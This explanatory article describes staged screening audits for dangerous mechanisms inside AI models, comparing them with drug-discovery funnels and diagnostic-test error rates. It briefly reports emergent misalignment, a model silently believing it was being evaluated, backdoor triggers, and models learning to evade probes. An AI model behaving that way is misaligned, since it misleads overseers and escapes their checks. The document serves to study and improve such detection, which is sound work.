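# Staged screening for dangerous mechanisms inside AI models

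## What a staged audit of a model's internals is

A staged audit is a search for dangerous mechanisms inside an AI model. A dangerous mechanism is an internal part, direction or circuit (a group of parts that work together) that causes harmful behavior under some conditions. The examiner first runs a screen, a quick but error-prone test, on every item in a list, such as every neuron in the network. The items it flags, called candidates, go on to slower tests, each applied only to what the previous test passed on. The slowest test, confirmation, changes something inside the model and measures the effect on its behavior. The items the screen did not flag, called discards, normally receive no further test.

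Watching a model's behavior takes less work than any of this, but it doesn't show which mechanism produced the behavior. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six small language models of one architecture on a task that requires working out who received an object in a sentence. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8% accurate, but one needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while the other five needed only two. Anthropic's interpretability team also expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Its example, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way.

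### The parts of a model, in a two-part example

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). After the final layer, the model converts the last list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

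*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit, small enough to follow by hand, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components of the model matter for this task. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

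The head and the neuron are components. A component's activation is what it produces while the model processes an input, which is a long list of numbers for the head and a single number for the neuron. Once the head has finished copying, the numbers at "Peace" are roughly the sum of a "Nobel" direction and a "Peace" direction. A direction that tends to stand for a single concept is called a feature.

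In a real model nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from the first one's activations. It rewrites each list of numbers $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

$$h \approx \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

and its training keeps nearly all the weights $z_k$ at zero for any given input. On "Nobel Peace" the weights for "Nobel" and "Peace" would be above zero; on "World Peace" the "Nobel" weight would vanish. The dictionaries are large. The one that Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used for a single layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features.

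Researchers moved from neurons to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but recent findings have weakened that reason. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in an open model of 35 billion parameters have one role, or one that far outweighs the others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a feature dictionary. An examiner can reasonably list either neurons or features.

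A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property. The simplest kind compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A probe at the position of "Peace" could learn to predict whether the previous word was "Nobel". Suppose a second head also copied "Nobel" to a place that no later component reads. A probe there would be just as accurate, but deleting the copy wouldn't change the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies this difference between what a probe can detect and what affects the model's output. Its experiments intervene on features and measure both how often the model's true-or-false answer flips and how far the probe's reading shifts, because a feature can change one without changing the other.

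Steering is the simplest way to intervene. The examiner adds a direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether behavior changes. Adding the "Nobel" direction to "World Peace" should push the toy model toward "Prize".

### Activation patching and its price

Activation patching is a more controlled intervention because it inserts only values that the model produced. An auditor runs the toy model on a reference input, "World Peace", and saves every activation. The auditor then runs it on "Nobel Peace", overwrites the head's activation with the saved one, and compares the score of "Prize" with its score in an untouched run. If the score falls from 9 to 2, the head's effect on this pair of prompts is −7. Overwriting an idle head would have an effect of 0.

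Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the contribution of a component $n$ as the size of this effect averaged over many pairs:

$$c(n) = \left|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, L(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{ref}})))) - L(M(x)) \,\big] \right|$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that shows the behavior, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is its reference partner. $M$ is the model's output, and $L$ is a score for the behavior, such as the score of "Prize". The "do" term stands for the overwriting. Because the absolute value is outside the average, a component that raises the score by 3 on half the pairs and lowers it by 3 on the other half gets a contribution of zero, whereas it would get 3 if the absolute value were inside.

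A patching result holds only for the prompts used to produce it, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Patching between "Nobel Peace" and "World Peace" finds the components that handle the first word but misses those that both prompts use in the same way. If no prompt in the set contained "Nobel", the head would appear to do nothing. Similarly, patching is likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, if none of the prompts contain the trigger.

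Patching also takes a lot of computation, because each component at each position needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, which is generous for a model of that size, patching them all for one pair of prompts would take a month. They instead rank all the positions with an estimate that takes little computation, then patch only from the top of the ranking down.

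Features raise the same difficulty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted to steer with each feature at a range of strengths, but called this infeasible for the whole dictionary. With fifteen nonzero strengths, two directions of steering and 44 prompts, each feature would require 1,320 answers. All 131,000 features would require about 173 million, and two other language models would have to grade each answer. They narrowed the list of features first, which reduced the number of answers to roughly 150,000.

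### Counting a test's mistakes

A quick screening test can miss dangerous components and wrongly flag harmless ones. Medicine has a standard way of counting both mistakes. The table uses the numbers from a worked example in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, but replaces patients with components. Of 1,000 components, 50 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

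| | Truly dangerous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 (hits) | 190 (false alarms) | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 760 (correctly passed over) | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous items that the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 190 of 950, or 20%. Medical texts such as *From blue November to broader diagnosis* usually give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate, or 80% here. Prevalence is the share of all items that are dangerous, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous, here 45 of 235, or 19%.

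Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous components are. If half the components were dangerous, the same test would have a precision of 82%. Inside a model, harmless components probably outnumber dangerous ones. If 20 features in a dictionary of 131,000 were dangerous, this test would flag 18 of them along with some 26,000 harmless ones, a precision below 0.1%. That is tolerable in a screen if the next test is practical to run on 26,000 candidates.

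The discards in the bottom row include a tenth of everything dangerous, even though more than 99% of them are harmless.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but grants that in practice they can shift with the population. This caveat matters more for models, because a doctor can usually check a test against a better one, while nobody knows the true column totals for a real network. An examiner can fill in the table only for a test model that contains planted positives, which are dangerous mechanisms that someone put there on purpose. The examiner then has to assume that natural ones are about as easy to find.

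### From the list to the report

A full staged audit has six steps: list the items, screen them, re-test the candidates, confirm the survivors with causal tests, investigate what they do, and report. It is modeled on drug discovery, where laboratories run a crude test on a huge library of chemicals and then test a few compounds carefully. No published audit appears to have run the whole sequence on a model and measured error rates at every stage. The full audit is still a design, based on parts that studies have tested separately.

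Ustaomeroglu and Qu cover the middle of a staged audit. They study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, makes it behave badly in general. They had versions of Llama from before and after that training, and wanted to find the features responsible for the change.

Their list was the 131,000 features of one layer out of 32. Later tests can't find a mechanism that isn't on the list. For the screen, they ran both versions on 44 prompts and computed how much each feature's average activation had changed. This takes little compute because one run gives the activations of all the features. They kept the 250 largest rises and the 250 largest falls.

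A changed activation may be a side effect, so the re-test steered the models with each of the 500 candidate features at one fixed strength. If a feature causes misalignment, steering the healthy model toward it should produce more misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned model away from it should produce fewer. Eighty candidates went on to the confirmation stage, which repeated the steering at many strengths and discarded any setting at which more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, since a model that answers incoherently can look harmless. This stage narrowed the candidates to the best 20 features.

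The later tests selected better features than the screen alone. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu retrained the model while restraining the 20 features they had selected, emergent misalignment fell by up to 95%. Restraining the 20 top scorers from the screen alone gave only part of that benefit, and restraining 20 random features had no effect. But the search started with a model known to be misaligned and a version without the misalignment to compare it with, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not have. The search also kept a fixed number of top scorers at each stage, so it doesn't estimate how many responsible features it missed.

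After confirming that a feature matters, auditors investigate what it represents and when it is active. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers narrowed GPT-4o's features down to ten that raised or suppressed misaligned behavior when steered, then read the texts that activated each one most strongly. A newer method uses two language models, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and checked these findings with independent methods.

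The report's contents depend on discipline in the earlier stages. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which runs a five-stage analysis of features, argues that researchers already have the techniques but don't routinely run them in order and publish every stage, including negative and partial results. One safeguard is to fix the candidates before the causal tests begin. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in arithmetic, the early stages only read the model. A fixed rule then turns the readings into a list of layers, a researcher checks the list, and the later stages may intervene only on those layers.

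He and colleagues went further by limiting the chance of a false claim. They registered each claim with a forecast of how many interventions it would take, then tested until the evidence was strong enough to keep that chance below a set level. Of 223 claims, 220 passed. This is the closest published work to the last steps of a staged audit with controlled error, but the claims concerned ordinary circuits and a refusal mechanism, none of which had been deliberately hidden.

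### Three things an examiner can screen

The items so far have been parts of one model. The same approach applies to the inputs and transcripts that pass through a model, where a probe might score every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a more intensive check. It also applies to whole models, such as when a company wants to choose which of several hundred fine-tuned versions to investigate fully. *AuditBench* (2026) works at the level of whole models, testing auditing techniques on a set of models with hidden behaviors.

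The same error rate has different consequences for different kinds of items. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 1,300 false candidates in a single screen of 131,000 features, but 10,000 a day on a service that handles a million conversations daily. The consequences of misses differ too. A wrongly discarded feature stays in the model and may act again, a wrongly discarded transcript is one event that went unnoticed, and a wrongly discarded model goes into use with its internals unexamined.

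### Who decides what is dangerous

None of these tests measures danger directly. A feature that represents deception may be active when a model lies to its user, but also when it writes a thriller or explains how to spot a fraudulent email. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which looks for traces of 40 kinds of attack in a model's activations, states that an alert means only that the internal state has departed from a harmless baseline, and that judging whether the attack succeeded requires separate criteria.

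*BLOCK-EM* uses two language models to grade answers on a five-point scale and counts scores of 4 and 5 as misaligned. On finance questions, where the model was trained to give wrong advice, answers that could ruin the person who follows them score high under a different rubric, because bad advice is the assigned task there. The dangerous column of the two-by-two table and the behavior score $L$ in the patching formula both depend on judgements like these. An examiner therefore has to decide which behavior counts as harm, and in what setting, before running the screen.

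## What drug discovery learned from screening in stages

A drug laboratory also has to decide what it is looking for before it tests anything. It picks a target, usually a protein that a disease depends on, and builds an assay, a test that measures a compound's effect on that protein. Robots then run the assay on a library of up to hundreds of thousands of compounds, each in its own well on a plastic plate. A compound whose measurement crosses a threshold becomes a candidate, which chemists call a hit. In many screens most hits are false positives, and each later stage removes a particular kind of them.

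### Checking the assay before using it

Dahlin, Sinville and colleagues looked for compounds that block Rtt109, an enzyme that helps fungi survive DNA damage (*A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation*, 2013). Rtt109 attaches a chemical tag to the proteins that package DNA. In their assay, a dye glows when it binds to a by-product that the enzyme releases each time it attaches a tag. A dim well suggests that the compound stopped the enzyme, but a compound can also dim the well by absorbing the dye's light or by reacting with the by-product before the dye does.

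Every plate also held wells with known answers. In the positive controls the reaction ran undisturbed, and the negative controls contained no enzyme. Laboratories summarize how well an assay separates the two with the Z′-factor, the version of the Z-factor that uses only controls:

$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_n)}{|\mu_p - \mu_n|}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_n$ are their standard deviations, which measure scatter. Suppose the positive wells average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative wells average 20 with a standard deviation of 3. Readings rarely fall more than three standard deviations from their average, so nearly all the positives are above 85 and nearly all the negatives are below 29. That leaves a gap of 56 of the 80 points between the averages, so $Z' = 1 - 24/80 = 0.70$.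 If both standard deviations doubled, $Z'$ would drop to 0.40. The usual minimum for a large screen is 0.5. Dahlin's team averaged 0.71 over 715 plates and re-ran the ten whose values were too low.

Laboratories validate the assay before screening the library because an empty hit list could mean either that the assay doesn't work or that the library contains no active compounds. Finalizing the assay first also removes the temptation to adjust it until the library yields a convenient number of hits.

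The last check is a pilot run on a small set of well-studied compounds. *Identification of Nsp15 inhibitors restoring interferon-dependent antiviral activity against SARS-CoV-2* tested 1,280 of them in triplicate, in a search for drugs against a coronavirus enzyme. The three copies agreed closely, and the run produced 12 hits. Dahlin's team ran the same kind of set twice, on different days, before each half of their screen. Their pilot looked clean, but in the full screen the readings drifted by about one standard deviation from the top row of the plates to the bottom. They suspected that the way the plates sat in the oven caused the drift. A pilot run can miss a small systematic error that becomes visible only over hundreds of plates.

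### From 225,703 compounds to three

In the primary screen, Dahlin and colleagues tested 225,703 compounds at one concentration each. They counted a compound as a hit if its well was more than three standard deviations dimmer than average, which gave 1,587 hits (0.7%). If the readings had been pure noise on a bell curve, there would have been about 300.

A software filter then removed compounds whose structure contains groups known to cause trouble in assays. This cut the list roughly in half.

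The team then ran the remaining compounds through a counter-screen, a test designed to detect only false hits. They left out the enzyme and added the by-product directly. Every well should then glow regardless of the compound, so a compound that dims the well must be interfering with the measurement. The team dropped most compounds that changed the signal by more than half.

The team next tested the remaining compounds at a range of doses. A real inhibitor blocks more of the reaction as its concentration rises, along an S-shaped curve, but more than half of the compounds showed no such relation. The team bought fresh powder of the rest, in case the stored samples did not match their labels, and about half of the fresh samples had a measurable potency.

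Every remaining compound had passed the same light-based measurement several times. The team then tested 54 of them with an independent method, which chemists call an orthogonal assay. It used antibodies that recognize the chemical tag itself, so neither the dye nor the by-product played any part. Only six of the 54 clearly reduced the tagging, and a second independent method, based on radioactive labels, confirmed three of those six. The other 48 had reproducible effects on the light-based readout that grew with the dose, but no clear effect on the tagging. Repeating the light-based measurement hadn't filtered them out, because repeating a test doesn't remove an error built into it.

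Repetition removes chance errors, so many laboratories re-test hits first. In *A Hybrid Experimental and in silico Platform for ITPK1 Chemical Probe Discovery*, a screen of 9,856 compounds against a human enzyme gave 48 hits. Only 18 of them worked again, and 12 of those were selective. In *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors*, a search for drugs against the parasite that causes Chagas disease, 18,098 compounds gave 372 hits. A repeat test and a counter-screen together left 180, and 163 of those were still active when tested in graded doses. Testing in graded doses removed only a tenth of the compounds there, but more than half in the Rtt109 screen. How much a stage removes depends on what earlier stages have left, so a late stage may remove few compounds only because the stage before it had already removed the ones it would have caught.

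The funnel ends with lead selection. Chemists group the confirmed hits into families by shared structure and pick a few families to develop. They look for potent, selective molecules that are easy to make variants of.

### A screen in which almost every hit was false

Two studies of AmpC beta-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin-like antibiotics, give the clearest measurement of how many of a screen's hits can be false. Some compounds clump together in water into tiny particles that disable enzymes indiscriminately. Detergent breaks up the clumps but leaves a true inhibitor's effect intact. Feng and colleagues (2007), in *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library*, used this difference to test 70,563 compounds at seven or more concentrations. They found 1,274 inhibitors, and detergent removed the effect of 1,204, or 95%. When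 they bought fresh samples of 31 compounds and tested them by hand, 29 behaved as the screen had indicated.

*Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (Babaoglu et al., 2008) then traced the mechanisms of the 70 compounds that remained. Twenty-five were beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin, which bond permanently to the enzyme. Another twelve also bonded to it permanently, but they react with many proteins. The other 33 either turned out to be clumping compounds or gave results that no one could reproduce. The team had hoped to find a new kind of inhibitor that binds specifically and reversibly, but the library of 70,563 compounds apparently contained none.

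But the library did contain some real inhibitors. The researchers used docking, a computer simulation of how well a molecule fits into a protein, to choose 16 compounds from it, which they tested at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray images showed that both bound to the enzyme as the simulation had predicted. So the original screen had missed real inhibitors as well as producing many false hits.

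Dahlin's team recognized the clumping pattern about a third of the way through their library and added detergent for the rest. The share of compounds that blocked at least half the reaction fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. The two parts of the library held different compounds, so detergent may not explain the whole drop, but this one-line change to the protocol probably prevented hundreds of false hits. The team could make it because they knew how the false hits arose. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a screen mostly flags features tied to long prompts could gain more by equalizing prompt lengths than by tightening the threshold.

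### Compounds that trigger many assays

Some chemical structures repeatedly turn up as hits, whatever the target. In 2010 the chemists Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway published a list of them under the name pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. According to *Assessing biological activities of polyphenols in the context of 4R*, they typically react with proteins indiscriminately, bind metal ions, or generate reactive chemicals through repeated cycles of oxidation. Some also glow or are colored, which interferes with assays that measure light.

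PAINS made up 6% of the library in the Rtt109 screen but 24% of the hits. Many laboratories discard PAINS at once, and this difference seems to justify doing so. *High-throughput screening to identify inhibitors of the MTB CARD•RNA polymerase protein-protein interaction* describes a search for tuberculosis drugs in which a sequence of filters reduced 1,242 hits to 1,054. The last filter removed compounds that had PAINS structures, showed signs of toxicity, or had been hits in many unrelated assays at the screening center.

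The objection to such filters is that they reject a compound because of how similar compounds behave. Of the 12,887 compounds in the Rtt109 library that contained a PAINS structure, 385 were hits, so 97% did not disturb that assay enough to count as hits. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* reports that 12 drugs on a list of essential medicines, about 3%, contain PAINS structures. In the Rtt109 study, Dahlin's team used garcinol, a plant compound already known to block related enzymes, to show that their assay could find a true inhibitor. Garcinol passed the counter-screens and both independent methods, but it contains a PAINS structure, so the team's own first filter would have rejected it.

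*Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* concludes that independent assays should settle whether a suspicious compound's activity is real. *Quantitative high-throughput screening assays*, a paper on blocking a signal that cancer cells use to evade the immune system, recommends loosening the filters and sending more compounds to counter-screens, to miss fewer active compounds. When follow-up testing is quick, a crude filter saves little time and may discard a real drug. The paper's assays were fast enough for one person to screen 100,000 compounds and fully check the hits, at a 2% hit rate, in seven working days.

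The same choice comes up inside a model. Some features are active on most inputs, and some disrupt the output however an examiner uses them, so both kinds might appear in separate screens for deception, violence and bad arithmetic. Setting them all aside would shorten the list, but anyone who wanted to hide a mechanism could then put it among the features being ignored. The screening center's record of which compounds score in unrelated assays is a better example to follow than a list of suspicious structures, because it is based on what each compound did. Even so, it is safer to use such a record to decide which candidates to counter-screen first than to discard any of them.

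### How many real actives a single dose misses

Follow-up tests expose a screen's false hits, but nobody tests the compounds it discards, so drug researchers long had little idea how many active compounds they were losing. Inglese, Auld and colleagues measured this loss in *Quantitative high-throughput screening* (2006). They tested 60,793 compounds against pyruvate kinase, an enzyme that cells use to extract energy from sugar, at seven or more concentrations spanning four orders of magnitude. Robots processed the 368 plates in 30 hours without a break. This produced a full dose curve for every compound, including those that a normal screen would have discarded.

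They then simulated an ordinary single-dose screen by using only the readings for one concentration. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the screen flagged 1,461 compounds, of which only 2% were inactive by the full curves. But it missed 845 compounds with clear dose curves, 40% of all such compounds. Raising the threshold to six standard deviations cut the false-positive share to 1% but raised the share of missed compounds to 75%.

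These errors occurred even though the assay performed well, with an average $Z'$ of 0.87. The $Z'$-factor compares strong controls with blank ones, and many real actives are weaker than the strong controls. Other actives had the steep part of their dose-response curve at a different dose. The library contained two samples of resveratrol with nearly identical curves, yet at one concentration a 50% cutoff would have accepted one and rejected the other.

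This is probably the most important result in drug screening for anyone who audits models. A probe that perfectly separates planted positives from harmless components could still miss most natural mechanisms if they are weaker than the planted ones. A sensible precaution is to plant positives of several strengths, including some so weak that examiners expect the screen to miss them, and to report sensitivity for each strength.

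Testing at many doses reduces misses, but catching false hits that come from the readout still takes a counter-screen or an independent method. Inglese and colleagues judged their single-dose screen against the same assay at more doses, so a compound that gave a false signal at every dose counted as a true active. Feng's team also measured full dose-response curves, and 95% of their hits came from clumping. Testing at many doses also multiplies the work by seven or more. The equivalent in a model would be to steer with every feature at several strengths, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu judged infeasible for a full dictionary.

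### Why a better test usually beats a faster one

Screening became enormously faster between 1950 and 2010, while the cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold after inflation. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation that applies to any search for rare items. They give each candidate two numbers, a score on the test, $Y$, and a true outcome, $R$, such as success in patients. The correlation $\rho$ between the two measures how well the test ranks candidates. The search keeps candidates whose score is above a threshold $y_t$, and a candidate is truly good if its outcome is above $r_t$. Precision is then

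$$\frac{P(Y \ge y_t \ \text{and}\ R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}.$$

Testing more candidates lets the searcher set a higher $y_t$ and keep only the top scorers. Scannell and Bosley computed precision over a wide range of settings, assuming that both numbers follow bell curves. For much of that range, raising $\rho$ by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improved precision more than testing ten times as many candidates. When $\rho$ was near zero, even testing a thousand times as many candidates helped very little, because the top scorers on a meaningless test are no better than the other candidates.

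A further calculation covers tests run in sequence, assuming that a tenth of all candidates are truly good and that each test passes the top tenth of scores. One test at a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests at 0.7 require 33, and three at 0.6 require 70. An auditor would want the same figures as sensitivity, the share of good candidates found. Among 1,000 candidates with 100 good ones, the single test finds about 71 of the good ones, the pair about 30 and the trio about 14. Four tests at 0.3 would find one or two. The search then discards most of the good candidates, but about half of the survivors are good, so the search would look respectable if only the survivors were checked.

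The model also explains why counter-screens work. A second test adds the most when it correlates with the true outcome but is otherwise unrelated to the first, as the antibody test was in the Rtt109 screen. A second test that mostly agrees with the first and correlates only weakly with the outcome can lower precision. Two probes trained on the same examples of deception will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has found deception.

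Scannell and Bosley add that drug developers rarely learn how well a stage's results correlate with success in patients. They judge each stage by whether the candidates it selects pass the next one, which is itself only a stand-in for that success. An early test can therefore look excellent because it predicts the results of a later test, even if the later test doesn't predict what happens in patients. In a model audit, a screen may predict very well which features change behavior under steering, but that is useful only if steering resembles what happens when the model causes harm in ordinary use.

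Their account of why drug costs rose is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. The calculation behind it is better supported. They repeated it with distributions other than the bell curve and often got similar results, with predictable exceptions. But the calculation is about precision in searches for rare items, and an auditor may care more about sensitivity. If the mechanism could be in any layer, an accurate screen that covers only one layer can't replace a fast screen that covers them all.

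### Testing for danger instead of benefit

Toxicologists have a problem closer to the auditor's, because they search for harm. To find chemicals that damage DNA, they run each chemical through every test in a battery and treat a positive result on any of them as a warning. The Ames test detects mutations in bacteria, and the other tests detect mutations or damaged chromosomes in mammalian cells.

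Kirkland and colleagues checked this rule against more than 700 chemicals with known carcinogenicity results in rats and mice, in *Evaluation of the ability of a battery of three in vitro genotoxicity tests* (2005). About nine in ten of the carcinogens were positive in at least one test, but so were at least three quarters of the non-carcinogens that had been through all three. On the Ames test alone, about three quarters of the non-carcinogens were negative. Adding the other two tests therefore caught more carcinogens but wrongly flagged most of the non-carcinogens.

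Toxicologists still debate whether the core battery should have two tests or three. Material from EFSA (2025), the European Union's food safety authority, describes one way to decide. Researchers searched five published databases for substances that passed the Ames test but caused mutations in live rodents, then asked whether a mammalian-cell test would have caught any of them. An extra test is worth adding if it catches dangerous items that the others miss, and its accuracy on its own matters less. Auditors could apply the same standard by recording, for each screen, the planted positives that only it found.

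### From the laboratory to the model

The table pairs each stage of the drug funnel with the closest step in a model audit.

| Drug funnel | What it removes | Counterpart in a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and pilot run | Assays that can't separate known answers | Run the screen on planted positives and on harmless models |
| Primary screen | Compounds with no visible effect | Score every component or feature once |
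| Repeat test | Chance errors | Score the candidates again on new prompts |
| Counter-screen | Hits that act on the readout | Steer with random directions; discard incoherent answers |
| Independent method | Hits that depend on one kind of measurement | Patch or delete a component that steering picked out |
| Graded doses | Hits whose effect doesn't follow the dose | Steer at many strengths |
| Lead selection | Weak or duplicate hits | Group features into mechanisms and investigate the main ones |

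Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search covers several of these rows. Their rule against incoherent answers works as a counter-screen. They did not run a pilot on planted positives, the step that published work on models most often omits.

The two fields differ most seriously in the consequences of a miss. Dahlin's team ended with three compounds and counted the screen a success, because a drug program needs only a few good starting points. Losing thirty others would have hurt nobody. But an auditor who reports three dangerous mechanisms and misses thirty gives false reassurance. Because drug programs can tolerate misses, their funnels set strict thresholds early and require a compound to pass every stage, a practice auditors should be slower to copy. Auditors would do better to use several lenient screens, let any one of them nominate a candidate, and save strict criteria for confirmation.

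Models can also change in response to a test, which compounds don't do. Clumping caused misleading results in laboratories for years, but it worked the same way each time, so chemists could prevent it with a little detergent once they understood it. Developers may train a model against a probe's score, which could teach it to avoid the probe without removing the behavior. Even without such training, developers repair what their screens find and release what remains, so the mechanisms in released models will increasingly be ones that current screens detect poorly, and a screen's measured sensitivity can go out of date.

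Drug developers can also eventually test in clinical trials whether a compound helps patients, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. Model auditors, by contrast, have no agreed reference assay for danger. Patching results depend on the chosen prompts and score, and planted positives cover only mechanisms that people thought to plant.

Each well on a screening plate also tests a compound in isolation, but the parts of a model work together. If harm requires two features at once, testing each one alone may show nothing, much as testing compounds one at a time would miss a drug that works only in combination. Testing every pair from a dictionary of 131,000 features would take more than eight billion tests, so an audit can test combinations only among candidates already picked out by another method.

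Auditors have some advantages over chemists. They can copy a model exactly, run it repeatedly on the same input and undo every intervention, whereas a chemist's samples degrade and the plates warm unevenly. On a small model, they can also apply the slower test to every component and count what the quick screen would have missed, as Inglese's team did with compounds.

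## How misses and false alarms add up across stages

Running the slow test on every component is practical only for a small model. For a large model, an examiner knows at best how well each stage does on its own. The examiner has to use those figures to calculate how much the whole audit will miss and how much of what it reports will be wrong.

### Tests in series

A staged audit reports an item only if every stage flags it, which statisticians call testing in series. For a dangerous item, the chance of getting through three stages is

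$$S = P(F_1)\; P(F_2 \mid F_1)\; P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2),$$

where $F_1$ means that the screen flags the item, $F_2$ that a re-test does, and $F_3$ that confirmation does. No factor can be larger than 1, so the sensitivity of the whole audit can't exceed that of the screen, however good the later tests are. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same problem in medicine. A patient whom the first test misses never gets the second one, so the second test's accuracy doesn't help that patient.

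The later factors are hard to measure because they concern only items that earlier stages passed on. Analysts therefore usually assume that the tests' errors are independent given the truth. Among dangerous items, a flag from the screen then says nothing about whether the re-test will flag the item too, and the same holds among harmless items. Under this assumption the rates simply multiply. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the rule for any number of tests. If stage $i$ has sensitivity $s_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$, the whole series has

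$$S = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n, \qquad F = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n.$$

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 features, of which 10 are dangerous. The screen and the re-test each flag 90% of the dangerous features that reach them, and confirmation flags 95%. Each stage also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless features that reach it. The table shows how many features remain, on average, after each stage.

| | Dangerous features left | Harmless features left | Precision |
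|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the screen | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the re-test | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| After confirmation | 7.7 | 1 | 88% |

About eight of the nine entries on the final list are real, but on average the list is missing 2.3 of the ten dangerous features. The chance that it contains all ten is $0.7695^{10}$, or about 7%. Later stages can remove false alarms because each one retests the remaining candidates, but they can't recover features that an earlier stage discarded. A fourth stage would remove more false alarms, but it could only add to the misses. A report can therefore contain almost no false alarms, or even be empty, when the screening has discarded a dangerous feature.

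Tests that can't be scored can add misses that the stated sensitivities don't count. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, note that software for testing AI models often records an attempt it couldn't score as a negative result. If a share $u$ of the dangerous items can't be scored, a stage's sensitivity drops from $s$ to $s(1-u)$. With 5% unscored at each of the three stages, the audit would find 6.6 of the ten features instead of 7.7. Steering carries this risk because a dangerous feature that garbles the model's answers at every strength could be recorded as harmless. It is safer to list such items separately as untested.

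### Flagging on any positive

An examiner could instead flag an item if any of the tests is positive. A dangerous item then escapes only if every test misses it, and a harmless item is cleared only if every test clears it:

$$S = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n), \qquad F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n).$$

Medical statisticians often call this parallel testing. With the same three tests, sensitivity rises to 99.95%, but false alarms rise to nearly 30,000. Other rules fall between these extremes. Böttcher and colleagues count 256 ways to turn the results of three tests into a verdict, and 65,536 for four tests. Most are useless, but two intermediate rules are worth comparing with the extremes.

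| An item is reported if | Dangerous features found, of 10 | False alarms | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests flag it | 7.7 | 1 | 1.01 million |
| The screen or the re-test flags it, and confirmation agrees | 9.4 | 199 | 2.01 million |
| At least two of the three flag it | 9.8 | 298 | 2.02 million |
| Any test flags it | 9.995 | 29,701 | 2.97 million |

The test counts assume that the examiner stops testing a feature once its verdict is settled. The series rule needs barely more than one test per feature, since only about 10,000 features reach the re-test and 108 reach confirmation. Applying all three tests to every feature and reporting only unanimous positives would take three million tests and give exactly the same errors, so the misses come from requiring the tests to agree, not from staging them.

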